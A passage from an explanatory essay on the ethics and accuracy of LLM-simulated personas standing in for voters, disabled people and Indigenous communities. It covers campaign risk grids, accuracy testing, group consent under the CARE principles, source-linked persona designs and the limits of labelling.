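| To compare messages or scenarios | Personas from a prompt or from voter data | Personas from voter data, with a human check to correct them | Personas with a human check, then live groups or experiments before launch |
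| To learn how voters make sense of an issue | A human focus group | A human focus group | A human focus group |

Novelli and colleagues illustrate the grid with an invented campaign with three messages. Simulated swing voters like message A best, then B, and show little interest in C. Live groups prefer B, and their doubts about A differ from those of the simulated voters. The campaign then uses a simulation to find weaknesses in B, revises the message and tests it on people again before buying advertisements.

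This is sensible, but the example also contains a mistake that the rules wouldn't catch. If real voters would have liked C best, nobody in the campaign would find out, because live groups can expose a bad message that passed the simulation but not a good one that failed it. A party could reduce this problem by including one rejected message, chosen at random, in each round of live groups.

The risk scale also works poorly for small groups. It classes scheduling as a limited, reversible choice. But if a party drops a visit to a deaf club because of a simulation, the party loses very little, while the club's members may lose their only chance to question a candidate. The scale should rate risk to the people left out separately from risk to the campaign.

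The paper also anticipates "results shopping", in which a faction commissions simulations until one supports it. If each run has a 20% chance of producing the preferred answer by luck, the chance of getting it at least once is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 0.67$$

after five runs, and 89% after ten. Novelli and colleagues therefore want one team to commission a simulation and another to interpret it, somebody inside the party with the power to demand a rerun or a human group, and an outside audit when the stakes are high. Verian makes a similar complaint about researchers who adjust prompts until the result fits, and asks for records of the prompt, model and date. Those records should include every run, or the four that disappointed the faction will simply vanish.

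Three uses are off limits however accurate the method is: simulating another party's voters to design attacks on that party, tuning messages to discourage a group from voting, and refining disinformation. The researchers concede that stating these bans isn't enough to enforce them.

They also worry about parties that obey every rule. Staff who rarely run human focus groups get worse at telling polite agreement from enthusiasm, and can't relearn the skill in the middle of an electoral crisis. This loss of skill is a form of crowding out, and it wouldn't be visible in any single decision to use a simulation. A party that never did such research is an exception, and might gain from a cheap simulation. So far the grid is a proposal supported by argument and an invented example. Testing it would mean comparing the decisions of campaigns that follow it with those of campaigns that don't.

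### Testing before use

Researchers often don't discuss whom their personas represent. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies published between 2023 and 2025. Only 22 (35%) explicitly discussed in the main text whether their personas were representative. In 27 studies, the target was just a "general population". Gender appeared as a persona trait in 25 studies, disability in five and sexual orientation in three.

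The 35% figure leaves out anything in an appendix, and a paper can discuss representativeness without achieving it. The review also covers papers from AI research conferences, many of them about personalising chatbots, so it doesn't measure how pollsters behave. Still, if most researchers in a field don't address representativeness in their main text, their customers are unlikely to raise it.

Batzner and colleagues propose a checklist for reporting the task, the target population, the source of the personas, how closely the setting resembles real use, the data and code, and the researchers' own backgrounds and funding. None of the 63 studies they reviewed stated how the researchers' backgrounds might have shaped the work. A checklist reveals gaps in reporting, but researchers can complete it and still have an inaccurate persona. Harry and Feng point out that even a perfectly representative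 set of personas would have fixed identities.

An organisation that simulates a group's opinions has to test the simulation's accuracy on that group and the topic in question. A good score in someone else's test is a poor guide, because results vary even within one subject. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) lists studies of political attitudes under positive, mixed and negative results. The organisation also has to repeat the test when the model changes, because Morris, Leff and Enns found in *Synthetic Sampling Report II* that a newer model isn't always more accurate.

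A reasonable rule would require the organisation to choose the largest error it can accept, collect real answers from the group without showing them to the model, and only then compare them with the simulated answers. If the limit is 10 percentage points on an evenly split question, the organisation would need answers from about 96 members of the group to be 95% confident that the true gap was within the limit, even if the simulated and real percentages matched exactly. Testing five groups would take about 480 people.

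By then the organisation has real answers to that question from 96 members of each group, so simulating the answers adds little. The test is worthwhile only if it also justifies using the model on similar questions later, which is doubtful given the evidence that errors vary by topic. For a small group, the human sample the test requires will often be the best source available, and the simulation will be optional. Neither AAPOR nor ICC/ESOMAR requires such a sample.

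### Control by the group

Accuracy tests leave the organisation in charge of how it depicts the group. The best-developed alternative comes from Indigenous peoples, who have long experience of outsiders collecting data about them. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles for Indigenous data: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. The alliance was responding to earlier open-science principles that data should be easy to find and reuse, which may not be good for a community that never agreed to the first use.

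The principles concern data, but they carry over fairly directly to a persona. Applied to the wildlife presenter Jarren, they would mean roughly this:

- *Collective benefit*: Aboriginal communities gain something from the videos, such as income or training.
- *Authority to control*: the communities concerned decide whether the character should exist, what he wears and which stories he tells.
- *Responsibility*: the creator reports back to them and helps them gain the skills to make such videos themselves.
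- *Ethics*: their view of what is harmful counts, including for later uses of the character.

This covers every element of control missing from the cases of Amina, Liv and Jarren. However, the principles are not enforceable, and they work best when the community holds something the developer needs. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected recordings of the Māori language from its own community and used them to build speech recognition. Its licence requires that use of the data benefit Māori, and a company that wants the recordings has to accept those terms, whereas Jarren's creator needed only a general-purpose AI tool.

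Indigenous peoples also often have governing bodies that can give or refuse consent. The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples tells governments to seek consent through a people's "own representative institutions". Women, blind people and tenants have many organisations but no governing body, which makes it harder to know whose consent would count.

Requiring every member's consent to a simulation would amount to a ban. If each member had just a 1% chance of objecting, a group of 100 would agree unanimously 37% of the time, and a group of 1,000 almost never. A majority vote avoids this, but a 60/40 result would leave 40% of the group depicted against their will. Those members may also be a distinct minority, such as deaf signers in a group whose members mostly don't sign.

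The choice of organisation can also decide the answer. Autistic people and their relatives, for example, have wanted different things from autism policy. The UN committee on disability rights gives organisations *of* disabled people, which disabled people lead, priority over organisations *for* disabled people. That is a good default for personas too, although members of an organisation led by disabled people can also disagree.

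The problem is more manageable when a persona makes a narrower claim about whom it represents. A tenants' association can authorise a persona to present its position under its name, without pretending to authorise one for all tenants. It could publish its members' objections next to the persona's statements. The Chinese students who checked an AI's replies in the Japanese dormitory trial were in a similar position, since the AI stood in for three named discussions and not for Chinese students in general. Under the narrower claim, a council can no longer say it has heard from "tenants", though being able to say so was often the reason for using a persona.

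### Designs that don't pose as testimony

Some designers avoid the question of who may speak by building tools without a simulated voice. NeuroDivSim, the hotel-booking simulator, gives advice through fixed rules instead of a persona. For instance, if the simulated attention level falls while someone fills in the search form, a rule produces the advice "Make orientation and the next action clearer", along with the step and the assumption that triggered it. The same inputs always give the same result, so a critic can find the assumption and change it.

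Beckefeld and Detjen tested an early version on ten people with experience in software or design. The differences between the generic, attention-deficit and dyslexia settings scored 4.70 on a five-point scale. This is a little worrying, because it shows that participants liked the differences even though nobody has calibrated the settings with people who have either condition. Beckefeld and Detjen warn of "accessibility theater", where precise-looking scores replace research with disabled people.

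*PersonaCite* (Truss, 2026) describes a system that searches a store of real customer posts at every turn of a conversation with a simulated persona. The persona may claim only what the posts support, and it declines to answer when there are too few. A summary afterwards links each claim to its sources. Truss also proposes a "provenance card" for each persona, listing where and when the data came from, which model runs it, how many users and messages are behind it, and which topics the data don't cover.

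The card would be a good standard format for the "what it was built from" part of a label. If the bus-shelter persona's card showed eleven posts by four people, a planner would know to conclude little from it. But a link proves only that somebody wrote something similar, not that the writer belonged to the group, that others agree, or that the writer consented to the post's use in a persona. Truss interviewed 14 industry experts, who liked the links but still worried about answers that went slightly beyond the evidence. The study didn't measure whether the answers were correct.

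More simply, a system that can find the relevant posts could show them, with permission, and leave out the persona. The planner would then read what four real passengers wrote, including where they disagree.

### What labelling leaves untouched

Most of the rules now in force concern labels, but a label does not correct an error in the persona. If 70% of a group support a policy and the simulation shows 38%, readers who see the word "simulated" know to be careful but not whether the figure is too high or too low. Labels also don't help when the simulation has no audience. A company that simulates villagers to find the lowest price they would accept for their land doesn't have to show anyone a label, and the villagers never learn about the simulation.

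Labelling also doesn't change the budget or who is invited. The transport authority could accurately label every comment from its simulated disabled passenger, state on the label that it hadn't asked any real disabled passengers, and reuse the label the following year with a new meeting date.
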